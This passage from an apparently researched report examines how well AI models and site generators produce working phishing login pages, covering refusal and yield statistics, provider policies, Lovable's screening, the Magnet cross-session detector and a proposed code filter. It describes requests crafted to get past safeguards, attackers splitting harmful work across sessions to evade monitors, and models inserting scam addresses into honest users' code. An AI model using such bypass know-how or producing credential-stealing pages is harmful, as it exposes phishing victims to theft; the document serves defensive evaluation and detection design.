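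The researchers designed the requests to get past safeguards, and 96.8% of the requests got a reply. The models would probably have refused blunt requests much more often. GPT 5 had the highest refusal rate at 19%, followed by Llama 3.2 at 11%, Microsoft's Phi at 9% and GPT 4.1 at 5%. No other model refused more than about 1%. Models refused 4 to 7% of requests with a screenshot, against about 1% of those with text alone. Part of that gap exists because the uncensored models, which almost never refuse, couldn't take screenshots.

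Of the 29,217 replies, 28,121 (96.2%) rendered as a proper page. But when the request included the real page's code, nearly 18% of the replies came out blank or broken.

### How close the copies came

To measure likeness, the researchers recruited 61 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each person saw a real login page next to a generated one and rated their similarity from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("nearly identical"). The average rating was 2.02, where 2 meant "slightly similar". GPT 4.1 scored highest at 3.05, ahead of Gemini at 2.94 and GPT 5 at 2.20. The commercial models averaged 2.64, the smaller open models 1.84 and the uncensored ones 1.66, but the difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant.

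The 2.02 is an average over only a sample of the pages in the study. For each model and brand, the researchers picked two to five screenshots, spread evenly over high, middling and low quality. This ensures variety but gives a model's rare good pages as much weight as its common bad ones. That weighting may explain why GPT 5 scored 3.00 for likeness to Amazon even though only 8% of its Amazon pages contained Amazon's name.

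The score also doesn't measure how many people a page would fool. The raters had the real page in front of them, which makes differences easy to spot. Victims compare the fake with their memory of a page they may not have looked at closely for months, usually just after reading a message that told them what to expect. A page with a score of 2 might deceive quite a few of them, but nobody has measured how many.

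Raters most often cited style and layout as the reason for a score, followed by a missing or broken logo. Automatic checks found the brand's name on 84.4% of the generated pages but its logo on only 18.2%. The logo figure looks too low, because the logo-recognition tool probably can't recognise the Wells Fargo logo. It didn't find that logo on any generated page or in any of the 19 Wells Fargo phishing kits that the researchers examined, although kits usually contain copies of the real logo files. Without Wells Fargo, the figure rises to 24% for generated pages, still far below the 60% for kits.

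### Pages that save nothing

For the function test, an automated browser opened each page, filled in made-up details that suited each field, and submitted the form. The researchers then checked whether those details had arrived in a file on the test server. Only 10,889 pages passed, or 38.7% of those that rendered. The other 17,232 failed for these reasons:

| What went wrong | Pages | Share of failures |
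|---|---|---|
| The server reported success but saved nothing | 7,061 | 41.0% |
| Submitting the form had no effect | 4,028 | 23.4% |
| The script sent the visitor to another site without saving anything | 1,991 | 11.6% |
| The server script crashed | 1,931 | 11.2% |
| The page had no form | 1,859 | 10.8% |
| Other | 362 | 2.1% |

The most common failure is also the easiest to miss. The visitor submits a password and the server returns the standard success code, but the password is never saved, because the script either has no instruction to write it to a file or lacks permission to do so. A tester who watched only the screen, or even the traffic between browser and server, would count the page as working, so the only reliable check is to look where the data should be stored.

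The test measures what a beginner would get. The researchers allowed for discarding a bad page and asking again, but they never corrected the code by hand. Someone with a little programming experience could probably repair many of the failures. But the test ended with a file on the researchers' own machine. An attacker would still need to host the page and collect the data without getting caught, and some pages that passed would presumably fail at that stage.

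### Yield per request

The share of requests that end in a functional page combines three of the measurements:

yield = share not refused × share that render × share of rendered pages that function

For GPT 5 this is 81.2% × 100% × 33.6%, or about 27%. The table below gives the same calculation for seven of the 14 models, using counts from Ji and colleagues' results. For the two uncensored models, Daredevil and Dolphin, it uses the ordinary requests, not the ones that stated the purpose.

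| Model | Requests | Not refused | Rendered | Functional | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 2,072 | 1,975 | 1,975 | 1,771 | 85% |
| Llama 4 | 2,072 | 2,070 | 2,037 | 1,611 | 78% |
| Gemini | 2,072 | 2,055 | 2,051 | 1,455 | 70% |
| Qwen 3 | 2,072 | 2,060 | 2,032 | 1,026 | 50% |
| GPT 5 | 2,072 | 1,682 | 1,682 | 565 | 27% |
| Daredevil | 1,184 | 1,184 | 1,070 | 313 | 26% |
| Dolphin | 1,184 | 1,184 | 1,063 | 98 | 8% |

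The yield over all 30,192 requests was 36%. The figures for the best models are more informative about the real threat, since an attacker doesn't choose a model at random.

All the yields somewhat overstate how well the models did, because they count planned requests rather than attempts. When a reply didn't have the expected format, the researchers asked again. They also marked 9,383 pages for a second attempt because of problems such as missing brand elements, and refined the requests before regenerating the pages.

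The functional pages in this table don't necessarily imitate a brand. Ji and colleagues scored function and likeness separately and don't report how many pages passed on both, but their figures do set some limits. GPT 5 mostly produced generic login pages. The brand's name appeared on 161 of its 1,682 pages and the logo on 85, so at most 246 of its 565 functional pages, or 12% of the requests, had either. GPT 4.1 left the name off only 117 pages, so at least 1,654 of its functional pages, or 80% of the requests, included it. The gap between the two models is therefore much wider for functional pages with branding than for all functional pages, where the yields were 27% and 85%.

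A criminal could still use GPT 5's generic pages, as the unbranded form on Tencent's EdgeOne service showed, but a generator can hardly refuse to make plain login forms.

### Comparison with real kits

The researchers also tested 64 phishing kits that attackers had used against the same four brands, drawn from a collection of 4,409 gathered between 2021 and 2025. Of the 64 kits, 37 (57.8%) worked, compared with 38.7% of generated pages. GPT 4.1, Llama 4 and Gemini did better than the kits, with 89.7%, 79.1% and 70.9% of their rendered pages working.

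The comparison is inexact. For the kits, the researchers checked where the stolen data was sent, whereas for the generated pages they looked for a saved file. They also couldn't verify 13 kits, because the attacker's address was still a blank placeholder, and they counted these as not shown to work. Without them, 37 of 51 kits worked (72.5%), which puts Gemini just behind the kits and GPT 4.1 still ahead.

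The price of a page is unlikely to deter anyone. GPT 5, the most expensive model, averaged 93 seconds and $0.71 a page, while Gemini took 22 seconds and cost a fifth of a cent. Since some pages didn't work, each functional page cost about $2.60 with GPT 5 and about a third of a cent with Gemini.

### Capability or willingness

Ji and colleagues conclude that strong models with imperfect safeguards matter more than uncensored ones. The uncensored models answered nearly everything, but their share of functional pages rarely exceeded 45% for any brand, even when requests stated the purpose. GPT 4.1 refused some requests and still reached 86% to 94%. If the conclusion is right, companies that run strong models have more influence over the problem than the spread of uncensored models would suggest.

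There are several reasons to doubt that the conclusion is as general as it sounds. One is that willingness varied little in the study. Because the researchers had designed the requests to get past safeguards, refusal rates ranged only from 0% to 19%. The share of rendered pages that worked varied far more, from 4% to 90%, so it was bound to explain most of the result.

*GuardPhish* (2026) tested eight openly available models. One of them, the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), was reluctant to help. It gave a valid response to only 2.5% of 200 requests for phishing web pages, so its yield couldn't be above 2.5%, however well it codes. Dolphin, an uncensored version of the same model, answered every request in Ji and colleagues' test. The two studies used different requests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but removing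 the refusals seems to have made the model answer far more often. Even so, only 8% of Dolphin's answers to ordinary requests worked.

The uncensored models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the comparison with GPT 4.1 is partly a comparison of sizes. Qwen 3, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters, had a yield of 50%, higher than any of the uncensored models. So at this size, removing refusals doesn't seem to make a model more skilled. But Qwen 3 refused only 12 of its 2,072 requests, so it had almost no refusals to remove.

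Llama 4 fits the conclusion least well. The researchers grouped it with the commercial models because they used it through a paid service, but Meta also offers it for download. It refused 2 of 2,072 requests and had a yield of 78%. It was already a strong model for requests like these, and anyone with powerful enough computers could run it without a provider's checks.

GPT 5's yield was a third as high as GPT 4.1's, and a lack of skill can't explain this because GPT 5 is the newer and more capable model. Refusals explain only a small part of the gap. If GPT 5 had answered every request and its pages had worked at the same rate, its yield would have risen from 27% to 34%. Most of the loss came from pages that it wrote but that didn't work. Many of these pages named no brand, and 347 of the 1,117 that failed sent the visitor to another site without saving anything. Ji and colleagues cautiously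 suggest that this redirect may be a harmless substitute for capturing the data.

OpenAI trains its GPT-5 models with an approach called "safe completions", which focuses on making the answer safe instead of treating refusal as the only safe response. This training may have caused the generic pages, though nobody has shown that it did, and the possibility affects how to interpret every test of this kind. If a page saves nothing, the model may be unable to write the script, or its training may steer it away from doing so for a fake login page. The function test records both as the same failure. A tester could distinguish them by asking the same model for an honest login page with the same features. If the honest version works and the fake one doesn't, lack of skill is not the reason.

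The low yields of the weak models also offer less protection than they seem to. Dolphin took about six seconds to write a page. With a yield of 8%, an attacker would need about twelve requests for each functional page, or a little over a minute of computing time, plus the effort of checking which page works. The poor look of the pages would probably be a bigger obstacle than the yield. When requests stated the purpose, the four uncensored models together had a yield of 27%, the same as GPT 5.

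The study shows that a model needs more than a lack of refusals to produce working pages, and that the small uncensored models of 2025 did this poorly, but not that they will stay poor. Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, produced functional pages 32% of the time, and its slightly larger successor, Qwen 3, did so 50% of the time. Somebody will presumably make uncensored versions of each new generation.

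### Newer models

The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and the Gemini model was a small, cheap version from June of that year. Developers have released much stronger models since then. Anthropic, for example, described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Its tests include finding flaws in a web browser, which is far harder than saving the contents of a form. A leading model of late 2026 would probably make the "saved nothing" error very rarely in an honest login page. If so, 38.7% is already too low an estimate of what the best models could do, and the outcome depends much more on their safeguards.

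OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists attempts to get past its safeguards significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it acts more safely when a user asks it to help commit fraud in tasks where it works as an agent. These claims don't show how often a request for a fake login page would succeed, because they only compare one model with another and fraud covers far more than web pages.

AI developers' safety reports usually measure whether a model's output follows the developer's rules, not whether a fake page would work. The main score in OpenAI's August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, for example, is the share of outputs that don't break the company's rules on disallowed content. By that measure, a broken copy of a bank's login page could count as a failure of the safeguards even though it can't steal anything. A working form with no brand on it would probably pass, and an attacker could add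 a logo in a minute. Whether pages work therefore needs a separate test, but there seems to be no public one yet that runs pages from the leading models of late 2026 and checks whether they save what a visitor types.

OpenAI runs these evaluations on the model alone, without a product's other safeguards. A company that runs a site generator needs to test with its filters off, to see what happens when a bad request gets past them, and with them on, to see what a customer can actually get. Guardio's score of 1.8 for Lovable came from testing the whole product before prompt screening began. Repeating the same script today would show how much difference the screening has made.

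## Screening requests and watching accounts

A company that runs a model or a site generator can act before a page exists and for as long as the customer has an account. It can publish rules, train the model to refuse, run a classifier over each request, ask customers to prove who they are, and review what an account has produced. Most of these measures depend on guessing what a customer will do with a page, which is difficult because an honest request often looks just like a dishonest one.

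### How the checks work

A trained refusal is part of the model, and the developer can change it only with more training. When Proofpoint described a scam site to ChatGPT in 2025, the chatbot replied that creating it would violate OpenAI's usage policies. Lovable had no such safeguard before its changes that July. Proofpoint's researchers got it to produce working phishing sites, including the server code, in one or two prompts, and Lovable added deceptive wording of its own.

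A classifier is a separate model that sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable. The company can update it without retraining the main model, and can choose how suspicious a request must look before the service blocks it. Reading every message with a large model is expensive, so some companies use two models. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) describe a design in which a small model reads each new message together with the conversation so far and passes suspicious cases to a larger one. This design also works well when few requests are harmful, because the small model can raise many false alarms if the larger one clears most of them.

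Identity checks on AI site builders can be minimal. In May 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two phishing pages on a popular AI site builder that let people publish without confirming an email address or phone number. The team also tested a builder by asking it for a Palo Alto Networks site. The trial account required a valid email address, but it didn't have to be a company address. The researchers stopped before publishing the site.

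Asking for a payment card gives the service a name and a way to link accounts, but phishers are unusually likely to have other people's cards. For a page with a bank's name on it, a better test would be proof that the customer works for the bank, such as a confirmation from an address at the bank's domain. The credit union's freelancer could easily get one, but a thief probably couldn't. Neither Lovable nor Vercel asks for this in its published rules. According to its *Phishing/Fraud Report* help page, Lovable does ask for proof of brand ownership, but from the company that complains about an impersonation.

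Account review looks at behaviour over a longer period. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes banning accounts that fraud networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, had used for scam scripts, translation and impersonation. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI later banned accounts whose owners posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. Anthropic also banned accounts and tightened its filters after finding misuse in August 2025. But according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025), the company didn't publish the prompts or network addresses, which other companies could have used to look for the same people.

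A model provider sees only part of a fraud. In a case study of a job scam, OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't independently verify what happened outside its own tools. A site generator that hosts its customers' pages can see more, because it can compare the request with the page that went live.

### Five sets of rules

The main companies in this field all currently forbid fraud, but their rules differ in how precisely they describe a fake page. The table draws on Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, Lovable's *Platform Rules* (2026), from February, and Vercel's *Acceptable Use Policy*. For Hugging Face, it uses the content policy as quoted in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

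| Company | Ban that covers fake pages | Exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Phishing, "including websites or domains that mimic legitimate webpages" | Authorised security testing, but only in the section on hacking | Warning, limits, suspension or termination |
| OpenAI | "Deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" | Case-by-case approval for partners | Loss of access, with a right of appeal |
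| Lovable | Fake login pages; fake banking, payments and crypto wallets; exact copies of known sites | Educational content, and fiction with a clear label | Removal or blocking, with a right of appeal |
| Vercel | Impersonation, phishing, and false claims to act for others | None listed | Restriction, suspension or termination immediately upon notice |
| Hugging Face | Fraudulent or intentionally deceptive content, including phishing and scams | – | – |

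OpenAI's general policy doesn't mention phishing by name, but its *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* lists phishing and fake storefronts. That document also forbids impersonating an organisation "without consent or legal right", a condition that the freelancer's job for the credit union would meet.

Lovable's rules are the most useful for someone who has to judge a page, partly because they don't always require deciding what the developer intended. They forbid posing as a brand "in a way that could confuse others", whatever the reason, and treat an exact copy of a known site, with its real name and logo, as malicious. An earlier version banned the "creation" of such copies, but the current one bans "publishing or sharing" them. Read literally, the new wording allows a developer to build a copy in private. The copy is then judged when it is published, when a mistake by the filter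 does less harm to an honest customer. But when Proofpoint looked at the service in 2025, only paying customers could make a project private.

Companies often train staff by sending them fake phishing messages to see who types in a password, which requires a fake login page. Anthropic's policy has an exception for authorised security testing, but it applies to the section on breaking into computer systems. Phishing is banned in a different section, which has no such exception. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for people whose security work runs into its real-time filters, but the policy doesn't make clear whether a training page would qualify.

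The rules also restrict independent tests of whether they work. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing". Anthropic forbids attempts to bypass its safeguards without authorisation. Vercel lets customers run benchmark tests on its services, except the AI ones. Without these terms, a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Because of them, however, the public relies largely on the companies' own figures, or on testers willing to risk their accounts.

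A clear ban doesn't guarantee quick removal. Lovable promises action within 24 hours on confirmed violations, but that may not include the time it takes to confirm one. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* documentation, reporting a repository opens a public discussion, which is reasonable for a dispute about a dataset but can alert the person who made a phishing page.

### Lovable's safeguards after 2025

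Lovable is the best-documented case of a generator that added safeguards after public criticism. It began prompt screening and daily scans in July 2025, and told Proofpoint that it planned account-level protections for that autumn. The first figures came in August, when Lovable's head of security, Andriushchenko (2025), wrote in *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security* that the company checked content against more than a dozen of its own policies and blocked about 1,000 projects a day. Staff had also taken down more than 300 sites in the previous two weeks.

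These numbers aren't enough to calculate the filter's recall, the share of bad projects it catches. Over two weeks it would have blocked about 14,000 projects, while staff removed 300. That works out to 98% recall only if every blocked project was bad and staff found everything the filter missed. The figures also cover every kind of violation, not just phishing. Lovable hasn't said how many blocked customers were honest.

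Lovable's *Enterprise Grade Security for Everyone*, a preview copy of its security page, reports a later figure of 10,000 malicious prompts stopped per day, and another preview from Lovable mentions more than 20 policies. The rise from 1,000 to 10,000 doesn't show that either abuse or detection grew tenfold, because the figures count prompts rather than projects, and one person may try the same request many times.

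The outside evidence from the first weeks is unfavourable. SC Media's *Illicit activity powered by Lovable website builder abuse on the rise* reports that Guardio's researchers built a malicious site after the new protections arrived and got no warning. It isn't clear whether this was the fake Walmart shop from Guardio's browser tests. The campaign Kaspersky described, which used fake wallet and antivirus sites on Lovable, also came after the July changes. These cases show that some pages got through, but not how many the filter stopped.

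Guardio's later scans also check for "bridge pages", which hide a scam at another address. This would cover the Tycoon campaigns, where the Lovable page held only a puzzle and a link. In its announcement, Guardio credits the arrangement with preventing millions of visits to harmful sites, but gives no recall or false-alarm rate. Nobody seems to have published an outside test of Lovable since, so how well the combined system works is unknown.

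### Why intent is hard to judge

Copying a login page is ordinary work. A company that moves its website to a new system needs the sign-in screen to look the same afterwards so that customers don't worry. Testers build copies to try out changes without touching real accounts. Staff training needs imitations too, and Cloudflare's *Vercel-hosted RMM abuse campaign evolves with Telegram C2 for victim filtering*, a warning about a real attack, advises organisations to run phishing simulations. A contractor who does any of this may have no visible connection to the brand.

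Isak and Dressman regard the reasons customers give as weak evidence, because a dishonest customer can claim any of these jobs. Stated reasons still help when people reveal their intent, as the attackers on DeepSite did when they asked for a page that rejects the first password, but a service that relies on such wording will mostly catch careless criminals.

Some requests for harmful pages look harmless. The two pages Unit 42 found in May 2025 advertised a free coupon and gift cards, and each linked to a site that stole passwords. Neither the words "free coupon" nor a button with a link would justify a refusal. The attackers controlled the site behind each link, so the builder's filter could have discovered the fraud only by following the link.

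Instead of refusing a doubtful request, a service could build the page with an invented brand, which is good enough for many tests, or hold back publication until the customer shows permission to use the real name. These steps take up some of an honest customer's time, but much less than a ban would, and nobody has to decide whether the customer is lying.

### Counting components across an account

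People can spread harmful work over separate conversations that each look harmless on their own. Magnet, Isak and Dressman's detector from August 2026, addresses this by recording what an account has obtained and ignoring the reasons its owner gave.

Experts first write a list of components for each kind of attack. For phishing, it might contain a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After each conversation, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). Magnet then combines the marks from all n conversations:

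inventory = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Here v₁ is the row of marks from the first conversation, and OR means that a component counts once it has appeared in any conversation. Repeats don't change the inventory, and components are never removed. Magnet flags the account when the inventory holds a large enough fraction of the components for any attack, with the threshold set by the company. A reviewer can then see which components the account has, which is more useful in an appeal than an unexplained risk score.

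Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios against two alternatives. One judged each session separately. The other, a "compression" detector, picked the 20 most suspicious messages from the whole history and judged those together. They compared the detectors by F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector can't get a high score by doing well on only one. The session-by-session detector had a precision of 96.2% and a recall of 44.6%. These average 70.4%, but its F1 score was only 61.0%.

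Isak and Dressman describe the test set as balanced, and their percentages fit a split of 168 attacks and 168 other cases. The last two columns below give the counts that this split implies. Magnet's precision is calculated from its recall and F1 score.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
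| Compression | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | about 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

Looking across sessions clearly helped. Magnet caught 51 more attacks than the session-by-session detector, with three more false alarms. The evidence for Magnet's particular method is much weaker, since it caught only five more attacks than compression. In a further test on 100 attacks, the researchers padded the histories with repeated material. At the highest level of padding, compression's recall had fallen from 59% to 43% and Magnet's from 73% to 66%. The results in between were erratic, and at one level compression had the higher recall, at 71% to Magnet's 62%.

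Magnet's high precision would fall sharply on a real service. Six false alarms in 168 is a rate of about 3.6%. If one account in a thousand belonged to a phisher, Magnet would flag 75 phishers and about 3,570 other people among 100,000 accounts, a precision of 2%.

The false-alarm rate might be different on a site generator. The harmless cases in the test were public ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts, and few of them probably resembled a year of a web developer's work. The credit union's freelancer might build a login form, write a welcome email and explain the hosting, all for honest clients. Because the inventory never shrinks, professionals who have been customers longest would be the most likely to accumulate a full set of components. Letting old components expire would help them, but it would also help a patient attacker.

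Isak and Dressman acknowledge that their study covers only two kinds of harm, phishing and homemade firebombs, and assumes that each attacker keeps to one user ID. They suggest that payment methods, devices or network addresses could link several accounts. Such links can also join innocent people, since everyone in an office may share a network address, and their separate work would then be combined in one inventory. Magnet also relies on a hand-written list, so it can't detect an attack that nobody has broken down into components. A list made for email phishing might well miss a fake investment dashboard.

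The study also can't rank the models that produced the test attacks, because the researchers ran each one only 20 times per setting. If a model gives harmful help in 10 of those runs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

### Honest requests that produce scam code

Sometimes the person making a request has no bad intent for screening to detect. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, begins with a person who asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token. The code sent the person's private key, the secret that controls a wallet, to a scam address, and the person lost their money.

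To measure how often AI-generated code contains malicious web addresses, the researchers started from databases of known scam sites. A language model read each site and wrote coding requests that a developer might plausibly make on the same subject. Four models from 2024 answered the requests, and automated tools checked the web addresses in the code. About 4.2% of the generated programs contained a malicious address.

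The researchers then built a benchmark, Innoc2Scam-bench, from the requests for which all four models had produced malicious addresses. People removed those that weren't really coding requests, leaving 1,377. *Scam2Prompt* lists 704 as concerning cryptocurrency and related "Web3" services and 673 as concerning other things. One is for code to add a shop's payment gateway, and another is for code to check in for a flight.

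Seven models from 2025 returned malicious addresses for between 12.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 47.3% (DeepSeek Chat v3.1) of these requests. GPT-5 did so for 22.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 for 34.3%. Gemini's rate was low largely because it seldom produced code. It wrote programs for only 799 requests, and 178 of those programs (22%) were malicious, compared with 25% of GPT-5's.

These percentages don't apply to everyday coding, because the benchmark contains only requests that four earlier models had already failed on. The 4.2% doesn't either, because it comes from subjects that scammers favour. Some requests name the fraudulent service, so the imagined developer has already fallen for the scam and the model only fails to flag it. Other requests name no scam address, but the models still responded with malicious addresses that weren't in the original databases. The study found 62 scam sites that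 the maintainers of one such database then confirmed and added.

Another weakness is that *Scam2Prompt* relies on automated address checkers for its labels. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such test sets, also notes that an earlier version of *Scam2Prompt* reported no measure of agreement between human raters. That version had 1,559 requests and found rates of 12.7% to 43.8%, so the overall results changed little between versions.

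Request classifiers, identity checks and trained refusals can't help when the model puts a scam address into an honest customer's code, because the customer asked for an ordinary program. The service has to check the addresses in the code it returns. Account review could make things worse, because a shop owner whose checkout sends card details to a scam address looks like a thief, although the owner may be the first victim. Before banning such an account, a reviewer should find out whether the address came from the customer or the model.

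### Models on the user's own machine

All these measures except trained refusal require a company to control the user's access to the model. Magnet's design assumes that the attacker can't access the model's parameters. Someone who downloads an open model has those parameters, and has no account to review. Uncensored models also lack most of the trained refusals. A licence can forbid fraud, but the developer can't see what happens on a private computer.

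Honest users also lose protection when they run a model at home. Chen, Saba and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 3, a family of small models that Google offers for download, and found malicious code in 34.9% to 41.6% of cases. A hosted service could compare the addresses in that code with a list of known scams before the customer saw it. People who run Gemma themselves have to check the addresses, and they may have no reason to suspect they need to.

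## Filtering generated code for credential-collection patterns

A service that generates web pages can check the code for phishing before anyone can visit the page. Its filter looks for credential-collection patterns, which are features of the code that show which secrets a page collects and where it sends them. The filter then compares the brand on the page with the service's information about the customer. These checks don't depend on the customer's stated reasons for wanting the page.

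Companies that host other people's code filtered it for credential-collection patterns before site generators existed. CodeSandbox, a service for writing and sharing web apps, says it began using static analysis (examining code without running it) against phishing around 2020. The analysis looked for patterns such as certain domain names and the markup for username and password fields.

In *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers*, Venturi, Colajanni and colleagues (2022) wanted hosts to recognise phishing kits as soon as somebody uploads them. They argue that fixed rules raise few false alarms but miss any technique that is new or slightly changed, so they trained classifiers on the structure of 2,245 kits. Training on 20% of the kits worked nearly as well as training on 80%. But the collection contained no legitimate websites, and the classifiers learned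 to identify which kits hide themselves, so the results don't show how many legitimate customers a host would flag.

### Reading the whole project

A generated site is usually a folder of files that contain markup, styling, browser scripts and sometimes server code. The filter has to read them together because the form and the code that handles it are often in different files. Many sites also build their pages in the browser, so the complete login form may not be in any one file. The filter needs to run these sites in an isolated browser and list the fields and text a visitor would see.

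A generator has an advantage over a company that scans published pages, because it has the server code. An outside scanner can detect that a page sends a password to a script, but it can't determine what the script does next. A filter with access to the code can detect a script that saves a password and then rejects it without checking it, which is what the attackers on DeepSite wanted.

The server code can also show that a site turns some visitors away. Venturi and colleagues found at least one technique for doing this in 920 of their kits (41%). They counted rules that block or redirect visitors, filtering in the site's PHP code, and a file meant to keep search engines away. Honest developers use all of these techniques too, for example to keep an unfinished site out of search results, so this signal is useful only when combined with others.

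The filter should run again whenever the customer edits the site, and once more at publication, because the customer may add a bank's name to what was a plain login form when the model wrote it.

### Fields that ask for secrets

HTML has a field type for passwords and optional hints that mark fields for card numbers or one-time codes. Models don't always include these hints, so the filter also needs to check the labels beside the fields against a word list in every language its customers use.

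One-time codes belong on the list too, because a fake site can pass them on to the real one. According to MDN, a reference site for web developers, this applies to codes from an authenticator app as well as those sent by text. The strongest sign is a field for a wallet recovery phrase, the 12 or 24 words that give full control of a cryptocurrency wallet. Wallet software collects it when someone restores a wallet, but few other legitimate products have any reason to.

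A filter for credential-collection patterns flags nearly every fake login and checkout page, but also nearly every real one, along with sign-up forms and password resets. Examining the page's structure more closely doesn't help much. Ji and colleagues compared the markup of generated pages with that of the real login pages they imitated and found similarity scores of 0.92 to 0.99 out of 1. Real phishing kits scored in the same range.

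A filter that looks for credential-collection patterns misses pages that collect no data themselves but send the visitor to another site, such as the coupon pages that Unit 42 found. Fake verification pages work in much the same way, and Trend Micro recommends countering them with defences that analyse the whole chain of redirects.

### Where the details go

The next step is to trace each secret from its form field to its destination, such as a database, an email account or another company's server. This would have caught the fake UPS site on Lovable, which posted card details to a Telegram channel. Small businesses also forward orders and enquiries to chat accounts, so the filter should treat a chat account as suspicious only when the form asks for a secret.

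The same step can check for the kind of scam addresses that *Scam2Prompt* found in code written for innocent requests.

A cruder rule, which flags any password or card number that leaves the customer's own site, would do more harm than good. Many shops embed a payment company's form so that card numbers go straight to that company. The rule would flag these shops but miss a shop that saves card numbers in its own files. Exempting a list of established payment and sign-in providers avoids most of these false alarms.

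An ordinary-looking destination for submitted data is weak evidence that a page is legitimate. The functional pages in Ji and colleagues' test saved the details on the same server, as a legitimate site might. The destination may also be missing when a filter checks a kit before its sale, because Venturi and colleagues note that kits typically have a place for the buyer to enter an email address for the stolen data.

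### Brand names beside login fields

A password field and a famous company's name are each normal, but the combination is less common. Ji and colleagues recommend that detectors flag brand text beside login or payment fields. They favour text over logos because models reproduce names far more reliably. Even in real phishing kits, which often include the original logo files, automatic checks found the brand's name in 90.6% and its logo in only 42.2%.

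Their data suggest roughly how many generated pages the rule could catch. Of the 28,121 pages that rendered, 23,724 showed the brand's name and 1,859 had no form, so at least 21,865 (78%) had both a name and a form. That share was at least 94% for GPT 4.1, which produced the most functional pages, but at most 10% for GPT 5, which mostly wrote generic pages.

A real filter would probably do somewhat worse. The researchers knew which brand they had asked for and searched only for that name, while a filter has to search for thousands. Some brand names are also ordinary words, such as Apple, Target and Chase, and not every form is a login form. The 78% measures only recall, because this part of the study had no legitimate pages on which to count false alarms.

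A rule that looked only for a brand name and a password field on the same page would raise many false alarms. Plenty of legitimate login pages have a button for signing in with a Google or Facebook account, and checkouts display the names of PayPal and the card companies. The rule needs to distinguish pages that claim to be the brand from pages that merely mention it. A brand name in the page title, or in the heading directly above the password field, suggests that the page is claiming to be the brand, while a name on a button that leads to the company's real sign-in service suggests only a mention.

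A language model can make this judgement better than a list of positions, but it has to read text that an attacker may have written. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) describes a phishing detector that instructs the model to treat everything in the page as untrusted and can give it a list of each brand's real domains.

### Who may use the brand

Once the filter has identified the brand a page presents as its own, it must check whether the customer may use that brand. A new page has no settled web address, so the filter uses domains the customer has verified, usually by changing a setting that only someone in control of the domain can change. It must compare these with the brand's known domains, because control of any other domain, even one with a similar name, is not evidence of a right to use the brand. Reference-based detectors make a similar comparison after publication, using the page's live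 address.

According to Malwarebytes, site generators let people copy well-known branding without verification, and moderation often starts only after somebody reports abuse. A service could verify only the customers whose pages show another company's name beside a field for a password or other secret, which would leave most customers unaffected.

Some honest customers, such as agencies, franchise owners and the credit union's freelancer, would fail the check at first, but most could ask the brand's owner to confirm the job. Staff training pages that imitate an outside company such as Microsoft are harder to approve, because that company hasn't agreed to the imitation. A service could restrict such a page to the employer's own staff.

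The check misses brands that aren't on the list. A list of the thousand most imitated companies would leave out most credit unions. A service could extend the list with public registers of banks and the names in its own abuse reports.

### From signals to a decision

The filter then has to turn these signals into an action. The table gives one workable arrangement.

| What the filter finds | Action |
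|---|---|
| A secret field, with no other company's brand | Allow |
| Another company's name on a button that leads to that company's real service | Allow |
| A secret field under a brand that the customer hasn't shown a right to use | Warn the customer and hold publication until proof arrives |
| The same, when the customer says the page is for training or disputes the match | Send to a reviewer |
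| The same, when the code also forwards secrets to a chat account or rejects every first password | Block, with a right of appeal |

The middle rows matter most because honest customers end up there. Microsoft does something similar in Forms, its survey tool. According to *Review and unblock forms or users detected and blocked for potential phishing*, automated reviews temporarily stop a suspicious form from collecting responses and alert an administrator, who can then take action. A temporary block protects possible victims during the review, and the customer doesn't lose any work if the filter was wrong.

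### Two rules on a million sites

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose customers generate 1,000,000 sites in a month and 1,000 of them are deceptive. Rule A flags any site with a login form. Rule B flags a site only if it has a credential field and a brand that the customer hasn't shown a right to use. Reviewing a flagged site takes two minutes.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sites caught | 950 | 800 |
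| Honest sites flagged | 199,800 | 4,995 |
| All sites flagged | 200,750 | 5,795 |
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 0.5% | 13.8% |
| Reviews per deceptive site found | 211 | 7 |
| Review time | 6,692 hours | 193 hours |

If a reviewer works 150 hours a month, Rule A needs about 45 reviewers and Rule B slightly more than one. Rule A finds 150 more deceptive sites, but each additional site requires about 1,300 extra reviews, or 43 hours of work.

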